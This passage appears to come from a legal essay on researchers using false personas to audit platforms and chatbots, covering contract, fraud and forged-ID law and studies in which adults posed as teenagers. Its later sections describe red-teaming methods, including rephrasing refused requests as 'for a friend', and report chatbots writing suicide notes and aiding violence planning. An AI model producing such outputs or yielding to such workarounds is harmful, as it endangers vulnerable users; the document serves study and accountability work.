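A logged-out visitor is free to scrape under Chen's reasoning because the terms do not apply. Under Alsup's, the terms may well apply to that visitor, but the operator cannot enforce all of them. Chen's approach is more helpful to a team that tests a chatbot without an account, since the team may not want to copy anyone's posts. But an operator can defeat it more easily, by rewriting its terms to cover visitors and making sure visitors see them.

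### Breach and court orders

The Center argued that it had not broken the contract because using Twitter's search function was not scraping, and that a ban on such research would violate public policy. Breyer did not rule on either argument. Researchers who use sock puppet accounts could rarely make an argument like the first, because a clause that forbids false identities usually leaves little room for interpretation.

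LinkedIn accused hiQ Labs of breaking its terms of service. hiQ scraped LinkedIn profiles to predict for employers which workers might quit, and it paid contractors who opened fake LinkedIn accounts to check employees' identities by hand. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit in 2022 but lost much of the case that November, when Judge Chen, who later ruled in Meta's case, found that it had breached LinkedIn's terms both by scraping and through the contractors' fake accounts. He left some of hiQ's defenses for trial.

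The companies settled in December. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction that barred it from scraping LinkedIn and required it to destroy the data it had collected. It also accepted liability under the CFAA for its contractors' use of fake accounts on password-protected pages. Because these terms were negotiated, they set no precedent on fake accounts, and hiQ, as a business selling a product, was a less sympathetic defendant than a university would be. The injunction should still worry researchers, because an order to delete a dataset can end a study even if the breach cost the operator almost nothing, though courts normally grant injunctions only when money would be an inadequate remedy.

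### Why X could not recover its advertising losses

Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. They cover losses that follow naturally from the breach, and more remote losses only if the parties could have foreseen them when they made the contract. Breyer illustrated the rule with Hadley v. Baxendale, an English case from 1854. A mill owner gave a carrier a broken crankshaft to take to the builder of a new one, and the carrier delivered it late. The mill owner could not recover his lost profits because he had never told the carrier that the mill could not run without the crankshaft.

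X's losses were even more remote. The Center scraped some tweets and wrote a report about them, and advertisers reacted to the report. When the Center accepted the terms in 2019, Musk did not own Twitter and had not reinstated any banned users. X replied that its terms warned users that policies could change. Breyer thought this argument would make every later change foreseeable and so eliminate the foreseeability requirement.

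Breyer's second reason came from the First Amendment. A company that sues a critic for defamation must prove that the critic's statements were false and, if the company is a public figure, that the critic knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. X did not bring a defamation claim, and Breyer concluded that it wanted compensation for damage to its reputation without meeting that standard.

The court relied on Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC (1999), which is closer to user emulation than X's case is. ABC journalists had gone undercover in a supermarket chain to film how it handled food. The chain sought damages for sales and profits it lost after the broadcast, but the Fourth Circuit denied them because those losses came from what ABC had published. X's lawyers conceded the equivalent point at the hearing, acknowledging that they had alleged no damages X would have suffered if the Center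 had scraped the tweets and then discarded them.

Under the same reasoning, an operator can still recover losses caused directly by deception. In Planned Parenthood v. Newman (2022), anti-abortion activists infiltrated the organization's conferences and secretly recorded its staff. The Ninth Circuit upheld damages for the infiltration and for the extra security that followed, because Planned Parenthood would probably have needed to protect its staff even if the activists had never released the videos. An operator could similarly argue that it should recover the cost of finding and removing sock puppet accounts.

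At the hearing, X also asked to add claims for dozens of hours of staff time, perhaps more than a hundred, and for anti-scraping measures that cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. Breyer agreed that these costs did not raise the same constitutional problem, but he refused because they were not foreseeable either. The Center had made a small, noncommercial collection of public posts and had already explained its method, so X had little to investigate. Breyer also rejected the argument that an operator can spend money guarding against a breach of any term and then recover it from the user. A study that ran hundreds of accounts and concealed them would be harder to defend on these grounds.

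X's later terms, from November 2024, set damages for scraping at $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in violation of the terms within 24 hours. The Center's 9,615 tweets would be far below a million, but a large automated study might reach that number. A fixed sum makes it difficult to argue that the loss was unforeseeable, although a court can refuse to enforce one that amounts to a penalty.

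### Early dismissal under the anti-SLAPP law

A company can do a lot of damage with a lawsuit that it eventually loses. California's anti-SLAPP law (the initials stand for "strategic lawsuit against public participation") lets a defendant ask a judge to throw out a suit aimed at speech before the expensive exchange of evidence begins. The judge applies two steps:

1. The defendant must show that the claim arises from acts that furthered free speech on a public issue.
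2. The plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning.

X said that its case was about data security, not speech, but Breyer wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He found that collecting data for a report is newsgathering, which the law protects at the first step even if the defendant did it improperly. Whether the Center broke a contract or a law was a question for the second step, where X had the burden of proof and failed because of the defects in its claims for damages. Breyer then struck the three state-law claims and refused to let X amend its contract claim, partly because he suspected that X wanted to prolong the case.

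California's anti-SLAPP law does not cover federal claims, so Breyer dismissed the CFAA claim under the ordinary rules. A researcher sued elsewhere may not get the law's protection at all. Some states have weaker laws or none, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in 2019 that the Texas law does not apply in federal court. X's current terms send disputes to courts in Texas. X had already sued Media Matters, another nonprofit that had criticized it, in federal court there in November 2023.

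The threat of a suit also affects researchers who have not been sued. Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been diverted, stalled or canceled. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit from X.

### The appeal

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute joined a brief asking the court to affirm the dismissal. The judges appeared skeptical of X at oral argument, apparently on September 30, 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's theory of contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling in the appeal, No. 24-2643, had surfaced by early December.

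If the panel affirms on foreseeability alone, operators can respond by drafting better terms, as X has already begun to do. An affirmance on constitutional grounds would protect researchers more, because operators could not easily avoid it by changing their terms.

### Suspension without a lawsuit

An operator can close an account without proving any loss. In August 2021 Facebook (now Meta) suspended the personal accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others involved in a New York University project on political advertising. The researchers had created Ad Observer, a browser extension that thousands of volunteers used to share the ads they saw on Facebook. The project did not require anyone to pose as someone else.

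Facebook had told the team to stop in October 2020. It said it was acting in line with a privacy program required by its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were public. Two days after the suspensions, a senior official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

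The suspensions interrupted the volunteer project and cut the team off from Facebook's archive of political ads and from CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread. In a sock puppet study, a suspension can both delay the work and ruin the results. If the operator removes more of the accounts posing as teenagers than of those posing as adults, the remaining accounts no longer provide a fair comparison.

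### Visa bans and deportation

Researchers also face government pressure unrelated to any contract. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Imran Ahmed, the Center's British chief executive, and four other Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. Singh and Raymond (2026) report in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* that the government accused the five of working to censor speech or of unfairly targeting US technology companies with burdensome regulation. Because Ahmed is a permanent US resident living in Washington, he faced detention and deportation. He sued, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

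The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study online platforms, challenged the underlying policy in March 2026. The government argued that the coalition had suffered no injury and could not sue, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). In *CITR v Rubio* (2026), Judge James Boasberg described the policy as aimed at foreigners whom the government considers complicit in censoring Americans. The coalition said the policy had grown into a campaign against noncitizens who work on misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation. Boasberg suspended the policy in July.

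Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's own case on September 8, ruling that a recent appeals court decision left her without jurisdiction, although he "very well may have valid causes of action". *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026), a post on the Center's website, quotes Preska's description of the government's case, in which the Secretary of State found Ahmed deportable because of his "lobbying and advocacy efforts" and presented this as a defense of free expression. Those reasons concern what Ahmed argued for, so a noncitizen researcher could follow every operator's terms and still face the same risk. Preska left the order against detaining him in place for five business days so that he could appeal, and the Center asked her to extend it.

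## The age-verification study and the law of fraud

Laws in Britain and many US states require pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, and many sites buy the check from a specialist company. Xiao and colleagues planned to test how easily someone could fool these systems. A participant would put on simple disguises and show the software various identity cards. Any teenager could try the same tricks, so a system that fell for them would not reliably keep minors out.

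The team designed the study with research ethics and the CFAA in mind. It worked with a student law clinic run by Boston University and MIT, set up its equipment to never access a system without authorization, and took strict steps to protect participants' data. But the researchers still had to show the software false information. The main legal obstacle was fraud law, partly because of the identity cards.

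Resolving the CFAA question does not resolve whether the study involved fraud, because the CFAA concerns entry into a computer system and fraud law concerns what a person gets by lying. Someone authorized to log in can still defraud the company that runs the system.

### The elements of wire fraud

The United States has no single law of fraud. Many federal and state statutes cover it, and the broadest federal one is the wire fraud statute, which carries a sentence of up to 20 years. According to Xiao and colleagues, a prosecutor must show:

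1. a material deception, meaning a falsehood capable of influencing the decision of the party deceived;
2. an intent to defraud;
3. the use of an interstate wire, radio or television communication;
4. a loss of money or property that would have followed if the scheme had succeeded.

The requirement of an interstate communication rarely protects anyone who works online. Some courts infer that a message crossed state lines if the parties' own state had no relevant server. Others treat the use of the internet as enough.

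A prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone believed the lie or acted on it, because the crime is the scheme itself, whether or not it succeeds. A researcher therefore has no defense in showing that the age check correctly rejected a disguised participant. A company that sues for fraud usually also has to prove that it relied on the falsehood and was harmed as a result.

Intent to defraud is harder to define. In a 2006 book on phishing, Jakobsson and Myers took "defraud" to mean taking advantage of someone, and suggested that researchers are safe because they don't intend to benefit. Xiao and colleagues think this conclusion is hasty, because a researcher may gain no money from a study and still get something that the law treats as the operator's property.

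The property must also be an object of the scheme. In Kelly v. United States (2020), officials had closed traffic lanes near a bridge to punish a local mayor. The Supreme Court threw out their fraud convictions because the public money spent on the closure was only an incidental byproduct of their scheme. A researcher can similarly argue that the aim of an audit is to measure a system and the account is only a way to do it. This argument is weaker than the officials' because they did not need the extra cost, whereas a researcher who needs an account sets out to get one.

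### When information counts as property

Researchers are usually after information, and the Supreme Court has decided two cases that pull in different directions on whether information is property.

In Carpenter v. United States (1987), a *Wall Street Journal* reporter had leaked the contents of an investment column to traders before publication. The newspaper lost no money, but the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions because the newspaper had lost the exclusive use of its confidential business information, which the justices regarded as property. In 2021 a federal trial court in California reached the same conclusion about Twitter's confidential account data in the prosecution of a former employee, Ahmad Abouammo.

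Ciminelli v. United States (2023) concerned a developer who conspired with a nonprofit's board member to rig the bidding for construction contracts. Prosecutors argued that the developer had deprived the nonprofit of information it needed to control its assets. The Court rejected this theory because economic information that would help someone make a decision is not a traditional form of property, and if it were, almost any deception could be a federal crime.

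The two decisions can be reconciled by looking at who had the information to begin with. The newspaper in Carpenter owned a secret that the reporter took, while the nonprofit in Ciminelli was only denied information it had never had. Concealing from an operator that an account is part of a study is like Ciminelli, because the operator merely fails to learn something it would have liked to know. Tricking an operator into revealing its unpublished safety thresholds is much closer to Carpenter.

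Most user emulation doesn't uncover secrets of this kind. A company can hardly claim that a chatbot's answer about dieting is confidential when any customer who asked would get a similar answer. The risk increases if the persona gives the researcher access to material that the public cannot see, such as internal test results shared under a promise of confidentiality with a researcher posing as a corporate client.

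A researcher who looked at confidential material but never used it might cite United States v. Czubinski (1997). The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that an IRS employee who browsed taxpayers' files out of curiosity had not schemed to defraud anyone. Xiao and colleagues warn that non-use would be hard to prove and that other courts might not accept it as a defense. The defense is also little help to researchers who intend to publish what they find.

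### Whether software can be deceived

Fraud traditionally involves a person who believes a lie, but in a sock puppet study or an age check, the lie may reach only a computer.

Aaron Swartz's prosecutors argued that this made no difference. They charged as fraud the way Swartz disguised his computer, which was to change its IP address and its MAC address, which identifies a device to the local network. But networks routinely assign new IP addresses, and no technical rule requires a computer to keep the same MAC address, so it is not clear that changing either one amounts to a statement about who is using the machine. A judge in one of the Bright Data cases later rejected a similar argument, made under California's law on unfair business practices, because IP addresses change all the time.

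A false birth date is a different matter. The sign-up form asks a question, and the researcher knowingly gives the wrong answer.

The best recent precedent for researchers is a cryptocurrency case. Avraham Eisenberg took $110 million from Mango Markets, a lending and trading platform run by smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically, by pushing up the price of a token and borrowing against his inflated holdings. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the trial evidence did not show that he had made false representations to the platform. *3 Rulings Show Hurdles to Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (Beville and Rahill, 2025) explains that Eisenberg argued the platform was "permissionless and automatic" and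 did not prohibit what he did, so nothing he represented could have influenced whether it lent to him.

That reasoning is less helpful to someone who gives a chatbot company a false age, because the company has terms of service and, as with ChatGPT's teen version, the stated age changes what the software provides. Mango Markets is more like a public web page that returns the same content to every visitor, however the visitor's browser identifies itself.

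Prosecutors have not given up on the theory. They charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud for taking about $25 million by exploiting automated trading programs on the Ethereum network. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported that the jurors deliberated for three days in November 2025 without agreeing. Prosecutors asked for a retrial. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, James's lawyer compared him to Eisenberg at a hearing in 2026, and the judge said she would not schedule a new trial until she had ruled on the brothers' request for an acquittal.

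### Paying full price after Kousisis

When Xiao and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, appeals courts disagreed about whether it was fraud to lie to get a deal but then keep your side of it. Five circuits required an intent to cause economic loss, and four did not. The Ninth Circuit, where many of the large AI companies are based, was among the five. A researcher who gave a California company a false age but paid full price for a subscription had a good defense there until the Supreme Court removed it in May 2025.

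The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) concerned contracts to restore a bridge and a railroad station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania's transportation department required bidders to commit part of the money to a disadvantaged business, which federal rules define as a small firm whose majority owners are socially and economically disadvantaged. Stamatios Kousisis, a project manager at a painting company, promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from such a firm. The firm only passed along invoices and checks for a fee, and the supplies came from elsewhere. The department was satisfied with the painting, and Kousisis's company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. A jury convicted Kousisis and the company of wire fraud, and Kousisis received a sentence of nearly six years.

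Kousisis argued that he had defrauded nobody, because the department got work worth what it paid. All nine justices rejected this defense. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a person commits wire fraud by using a material falsehood to induce someone into a deal that costs them money or property, even without meaning to leave them worse off. Lawyers call this fraudulent inducement. Barrett reasoned that the statute covers schemes to "obtain" money or property, and that an art collector who pays a fair price for a sculpture has still obtained it. She also cited an 1840 Maine case in which a man traded a horse by falsely claiming it was one called the Charley. The Maine court upheld his conviction although he insisted that the horse was just as good.

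Paying full price is now a much weaker defense for researchers, though it still helps. A company that sues for deceit must show an actual economic loss, as Barrett acknowledged, and that is hard to show when the researcher paid in full for a subscription. Payment is also evidence that the researcher wasn't trying to get something for nothing.

Kousisis also differs from the case of a researcher with a subscription because the Pennsylvania department handed over money, whereas a chatbot company receives money and provides a service. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that access to the chatbot is property in the traditional sense. The justices had no reason to consider that question, and a defense lawyer would probably raise it early.

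Kousisis may also have weakened the protection that Ciminelli gave to people who conceal their purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025), the outcome of some cases may depend less on the facts than on how prosecutors frame them. If they charge a researcher with depriving the operator of information about the study, Ciminelli is a good defense. If they charge instead that the researcher lied to obtain an account that the operator would otherwise have refused, they can rely on Kousisis. Barrett distinguished the two theories because fraudulent inducement protects the victim's money or property, not its right to be informed, but this distinction may do little to help a researcher who concealed the same fact in either case.

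### How much the lie has to matter

Kousisis warned that the Court's rule would turn every lie told to get a deal into a federal crime. Barrett answered that materiality would prevent this, since prosecutors must still prove that the falsehood was important enough. But the justices did not decide how important that is, because Kousisis had not contested the point. They left two possible tests open:

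- Under the traditional test, a falsehood is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. It is also material if the speaker knew, or should have known, that this particular recipient would probably consider it important.
- Under the essence-of-the-bargain test, a falsehood is material only if it concerns the heart of what the parties are exchanging.

Unusually, the government argued for the stricter test and the defendants for the looser one. According to an analysis on SCOTUSblog, the government is unlikely to retreat from that position now. Keeping the stricter test would help researchers, because the essence of a chatbot subscription is access in return for a monthly fee. But courts don't have to adopt the test the government prefers, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* describes the law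 on materiality as "deeply unsettled". The same test comes up under the False Claims Act, the civil law against defrauding the government, and rulings under that act could influence criminal cases. *The essence of the bargain* (Granston, Fulham and colleagues, 2026) discusses the test under that act in light of Kousisis.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined Barrett's opinion but doubted that Kousisis's lie was material. He wrote that the contracts were for repairing bridges and contained more than a thousand pages of obligations, many of which had little to do with the repairs. If the government regularly pays contractors it knows are breaking a rule, that is strong evidence that the rule isn't material. Thomas thought that widespread and notorious violations might support the same conclusion. A researcher could use this argument against an operator that knows many of its users give false names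 and lets them stay. The argument would be less convincing for false ages if the operator has built software to detect them, because spending money on detection is evidence that the operator cares about them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed with Thomas. She wrote that "lots of people do it" is not a defense, and that the defendants would not have needed an elaborate scheme to hide their violation if the department hadn't minded it. The same reasoning could be used against researchers. A good study may involve separate IP addresses, a believable browsing history and prompts written in a teenager's style. These help make the results valid, but a prosecutor could present them as evidence that the team knew the truth would matter to the operator.

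Sotomayor agreed with the outcome in Kousisis but thought that Barrett went further than necessary. She worried about people who deliver exactly what they promised and lie about something else. One of her examples was a housing developer who beats rival bidders by claiming to want to raise a family in a home, and then pays the full amount of the bid. Sotomayor wrote that, on the government's view, the developer might be guilty of a federal crime if a jury considered the lie material. A researcher who buys a subscription under a false persona is in much the same position as the developer.

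Justice Neil Gorsuch wanted to require prosecutors to show that the victim did not receive what the defendant had promised. He gave the example of a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction, gets the job and does it very well. Her lie was material, because most parents would want to know about the conviction, but in his view she is not a criminal, since the parents got the child care they paid for. His requirement would protect a researcher who pays the agreed price and otherwise uses the product as a customer would.

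The majority rejected Gorsuch's view in a footnote. Barrett wrote that an injury occurs when someone parts with property because of a material falsehood. Gorsuch called the footnote unsound dicta, meaning a remark the case did not require and later courts need not follow, but Barrett called it essential to the holding. Seven justices signed the opinion, so lower courts will probably take the footnote seriously.

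### Undercover reporters and the purpose of the lie

Undercover journalists have faced fraud claims for decades, and researchers can draw an argument based on intent from their cases. The most helpful is Desnick v. ABC (1995), in which the Seventh Circuit also commented on housing testers. People working for ABC had posed as patients and taken hidden cameras into an eye doctor's offices. The federal appeals court rejected the resulting claims for trespass, wiretapping, invasion of privacy and fraud. On fraud, it reasoned that the only scheme was "to expose publicly any bad practices" the team discovered, and that such a scheme is not fraudulent.

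Xiao and colleagues conclude from the decision that some courts appear less willing to uphold a fraud claim when the deception uncovers inappropriate behavior. If that were the whole rule, researchers' legal risk would depend on their results, and they would face more risk for finding a chatbot safe for teenagers than for finding it harmful. The Seventh Circuit's wording supports a better rule. Intent to defraud depends on what a person planned, and a plan to expose any bad practices is the same whether or not the study finds any. A protocol written before the study begins would be good evidence of that plan.

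Desnick has limits as a precedent. It was a civil case about state fraud law, so it does not bind a court applying the federal wire fraud statute, and it is three decades older than Kousisis. Its reasoning better fits a study that tests what a chatbot tells a supposed teenager, because such a test can expose any bad practice. A study that uses false personas to copy a company's product, or to collect data for sale, has a different purpose and could not rely on Desnick.

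Other undercover reporters have lost. In Dietemann v. Time (1971), the Ninth Circuit upheld a privacy claim against journalists who took a hidden camera into a man's home, where he offered dubious medical treatments. The Desnick court distinguished that case because the eye doctor's offices were a place of business. A chatbot that anyone can sign up for is more like the offices than the home. The First Amendment adds limited protection, because the Supreme Court decision that protected lies about military medals did not extend that protection to fraud.

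### Four versions of one purchase

Suppose the 29-year-old researcher from the dieting test wants to examine a chatbot's $20-a-month version. The legal risk depends heavily on how the researcher gets access and what they learn.

The researcher registers as a 16-year-old and pays $20. The company would have sold a 29-year-old the same subscription at the same price, so the lie affects the account's safeguards but not the sale. The lie might still be material under the traditional test, because the company considers age when deciding what to provide, but probably not under the essence-of-the-bargain test. The researcher could also argue that access to a chatbot isn't property and that the plan was to expose bad practice. A conviction on these facts is possible but unlikely. The researcher's defence would be weaker if the company sold the product only to schoolchildren, because it would then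 have refused the sale without the lie.

In the student-discount version, the researcher falsely claims to be a student and pays $10. The company receives less money than it would have if it had known the truth, and the lie concerns the price, which is part of the essence of any purchase. Even Gorsuch's babysitter rule would not help the researcher, because the company gave the discount in return for student status that the researcher didn't have. The Supreme Court has treated a government's right to unpaid taxes as property, and a prosecutor could make a similar argument about the missing $10. A federal charge over such a small amount would be surprising, but this version fits the statute better than any other that doesn't involve a forged document. Researchers can easily avoid the problem by paying full price, unless the study is about the discount itself.

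**Confidential information.** The researcher pays the full $20 but also poses as an employee of a large customer, and a sales representative sends unpublished figures on how often the safeguards fail. The subscription price no longer matters much, because under Carpenter the figures may be the company's property, and the researcher lied to get them. Kelly would not help the researcher, because the aim of the deception was to get the information. The best defense would be Desnick, particularly if the figures showed that the company had misled the public about children's safety. A researcher who obtained the same failure rate by asking the chatbot hundreds of questions would have taken nothing confidential.

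The company's software flags the stated age as doubtful and requests proof, so the researcher holds a forged identity card up to the camera. The wire fraud analysis resembles the one for the false birth date, except that the card makes the deception look more deliberate and the request for proof shows that the company wanted to verify the age. The more serious problem is that the card may itself be illegal.

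### Forged cards and film props

Among other things, section 1028 of the federal criminal code forbids people to knowingly produce a false identity document without lawful authority, if there is a federal connection such as an effect on interstate commerce. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that the maker planned to obtain money or property, so most of the defenses to wire fraud are irrelevant. This is why Xiao and colleagues consider research that alters government documents uniquely challenging. Their own disguises, such as false beards, could raise a question of fraud, but they are not identity documents.

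Two related statutes add to the risk. Section 1029 covers fraud with payment cards, account numbers and similar means of access. Section 1028A adds two years in prison for using another person's identity without lawful authority while committing certain felonies, including wire fraud. Using a card borrowed from a real person is therefore riskier in this respect than using one with an invented name. The owner's consent may not remove this risk, because several appeals courts have held that a person cannot give someone else lawful authority to use their identity for a crime.

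A study of whether software can detect forgeries needs forgeries that are good enough to be a fair test, and those are the ones most likely to be illegal. Making them deliberately poor may not be a safe way out either, because courts disagree about whether quality matters:

- In United States v. Gomes (1992), the First Circuit held that a counterfeit Social Security card had to have "enough verisimilitude to deceive an ordinary person".
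- In 2019 a federal trial court in California declined to add a requirement of sufficient quality to section 1028. The case was an earlier stage of Planned Parenthood's suit against undercover activists.

The activists had used fake identity cards to get into a conference. The court let Planned Parenthood proceed with a claim under RICO, the federal racketeering law, with the identity-document offense as one of the underlying crimes. An age-verification company that discovered a forged card could try to bring the same kind of claim without a prosecutor, but it would also have to prove the other elements of racketeering, including a pattern of such crimes and an injury to its business or property.

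Xiao and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn from film and television. Prop makers regularly make convincing passports and driver's licenses, although they have no general exemption from the laws on false documents. To manage the risk, they make documents that look real on camera but would not pass as real anywhere else, check that the names on them do not belong to real people, and collect and destroy them afterward.

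The comparison with film props works rather well for an online age check, which has only the camera image to go on. A card that is blank on the back and far too light could still pass the software's inspection, though no bartender would accept it. The important difference is that a film's audience knows it is watching fiction, and nobody lets an actor into a bar because of a prop. The researcher's card has to deceive the system it was made for, or at least might do so, and that system controls access to a real service. Film practice shows how to keep a forgery from causing harm elsewhere, but it does not show that using one against a live age check is lawful.

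Other researchers have found ways to alter documents less. In 2019 Di Martino and colleagues studied how organizations verified people who requested their own personal data. They edited only photocopies, and changed only the signature and expiry date because people could black out those fields anyway when sending a copy as proof of identity. This method is hard to apply to age checks, where a meaningful test usually requires a false birth date or photograph. Xie and colleagues (2024) built a collection of synthetic identity cards, including fraudulent versions, for training detection software. Researchers can use such a collection to test software they run themselves, but not to learn how a commercial system behaves on a live website.

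### Threats and recorded cases

No prosecutor is known to have charged a researcher with wire fraud for using a false persona in an audit or a chatbot test. Xiao and colleagues describe the Swartz prosecution as probably the most famous use of the wire fraud statute against research activity. Prosecutors also charged Swartz with CFAA violations. The case shows that they were once willing to use the fraud theory against someone who copied academic articles, but not that the theory is correct.

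The risk from forged documents has a firmer basis because a court has allowed a claim over fake cards against people who said they were investigating wrongdoing. A team that shows a one-sided card to a camera and affects no bystanders would be a much less attractive target than activists who deceived conference staff in person. But the team would still rely more on the restraint of prosecutors and companies than on any clear rule.

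That restraint is least certain when a study embarrasses a government. In 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against someone who had found and disclosed that a state website exposed private data. The discovery had not required a false identity, and no charges followed. Xiao and colleagues worry that a state that requires age verification might use fraud law against researchers who show that the technology doesn't work. Their planned study could have produced such a finding, and a participant with a forged card would have given the state a plausible charge.

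Congress could reduce the uncertainty by amending the wire fraud statute. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including a requirement of economic harm, a strict definition of materiality and a minimum transaction value. None is specific to research, but even a low minimum would exclude a $20 subscription. That change would not affect liability for the forged card, which falls under a different statute.

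## Adults posing as teenagers to chatbots

Researchers cannot ethically use a suicidal 13-year-old to test a chatbot's responses, so an adult usually poses as one. The adult misleads the operator about their age but seldom affects anyone else, and if the account is free, there is little basis for a fraud claim. These studies are more vulnerable to scientific criticism than to legal claims. Even an operator that doesn't want to sue can argue that real teenagers don't talk that way, or that the test measured something other than its product.

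### Three invented 13-year-olds

The best-known study of this kind is *Fake Friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that X had previously sued. Researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old in the United States. "Bridget" was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and recorded their screens for up to two hours per conversation. They accepted ChatGPT's suggestions for what to discuss next if these seemed likely to produce something harmful. When ChatGPT refused a request, they said it was for a friend or a presentation.

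The researchers labeled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behavior. Bridget and Brad each received a harmful answer within two minutes of registering, and Sophie received one within 20 minutes. After 72 minutes, ChatGPT had written suicide notes for Bridget. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), they found that the chatbot typically warned against risky activity but then gave detailed, personalized plans for it.

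The Center also sent each of the 60 prompts to ChatGPT's API 20 times. It judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful, and most news coverage repeated this figure. One researcher labeled the responses, a second checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. The report doesn't say how often the first two disagreed.

OpenAI did not dispute particular findings, but replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT recognizes and responds to sensitive situations. In the following months it introduced parental controls and began building the teen version described earlier. The study is therefore evidence about GPT-4o in the summer of 2025, not about what a teenager would see today.

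### What the 53% measures

The study used false ages in one half and got the 53% from the other, which sent prompts through the API. An API request does not include an account holder's birth date, and only one of the 60 prompts states an age, although several mention school or parents. The 53% is therefore mostly a rate for users of unknown age, and the Center could have obtained it without inventing any users.

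The 1,200 responses are also less informative than answers to 1,200 independent questions would be. Only 36 of the 60 prompts ever produced a harmful response from the API. Those 36 account for 720 responses, of which 638, or about 89%, were harmful. Repeating each prompt 20 times showed that the failures were consistent, but it did not add new kinds of question. The 60 prompts were not a random sample of what vulnerable teenagers ask. Even if they had been, the margin of error would have been at least 11 percentage points, compared with about three for 1,200 independent questions. The list includes requests that a careful adult would refuse, as well as questions about which foods relieve stress and whether steroids make people taller, and a different mixture would have given a different percentage of harmful responses.

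The three accounts show that in July 2025 a person could register for ChatGPT as a 13-year-old, give no evidence of parental consent and immediately discuss self-harm. One account is enough to establish this, but it has to be registered with a child's birth date. The accounts also show that ChatGPT could give the recorded answers to a user registered as a child.

The results don't show that ChatGPT ignored the child's age. To test that, the Center needed a control persona, such as a 35-year-old Bridget who sent the same messages, but it does not mention one in its method. ChatGPT might have given adults the same answers or worse ones. The missing comparison matters more to a court deciding whether OpenAI treated minors differently from adults than to a parent who wants to know whether the answers are dangerous.

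The Center found that 75% of the prompts led to harm in the app, against 60% through the API. It suggested that hidden instructions in the app might make the model more compliant, but the workarounds and longer conversations in the app could also explain the gap. A year later, Steel and colleagues audited several systems and found the lowest rate of harmful content (under 2%) in an API and the highest (roughly two-thirds) in a consumer product. For ChatGPT, however, they found more harmful content through the API than in the app, as described earlier, so a researcher can't treat API results as either a worst case or a best case for the app.

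Opening the fake teenage accounts almost certainly broke OpenAI's terms, which require accurate registration information. The Center used those accounts for three conversations. Its headline figure came from the API tests, which needed no false identity and carried much less legal risk.

### Ten chatbots and a psychiatrist's test

In *Killer Apps* (2026), a later project with CNN, the Center tested whether chatbots would help a troubled teenager plan a violent attack. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-funded program, the team set up accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland on ten platforms. The team used 18 scenarios and, according to eWEEK's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*, gradually steered each conversation from grievance and distress toward planning, which is closer to how a real exchange might develop than a single blunt request.

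The security association ASIS reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses. Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem, while Google and OpenAI said they had released newer models since the tests.

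This design is better for comparing chatbots. Even if the scenarios were unrealistic, they were unrealistic for all ten companies, and Claude's refusals show that refusing was technically possible. But the personas may have differed slightly, because Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults and the account on Claude presumably gave an older age. If so, the chatbot with the safest result had less evidence that its user was a child.

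Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist, used a narrower measure in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He wrote three fictional teenagers with mental health problems and had each one seek support for two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. He put all six proposals to ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. They endorsed the proposal in 19 of the 60 cases, or 32%. Four chatbots endorsed at least half of the proposals, and none opposed all six.

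Clark counted only explicit endorsement, which leaves less room for argument than the Center's category of answers that could result in unsafe behavior. His cases also drew on the kinds of problem that therapists see in adolescents. But 60 exchanges is a small sample, and with one attempt per proposal, chance could easily change an individual chatbot's score. The Center repeated its prompts often enough to rule out chance results, so the two approaches complement each other.

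### Sounding like a teenager

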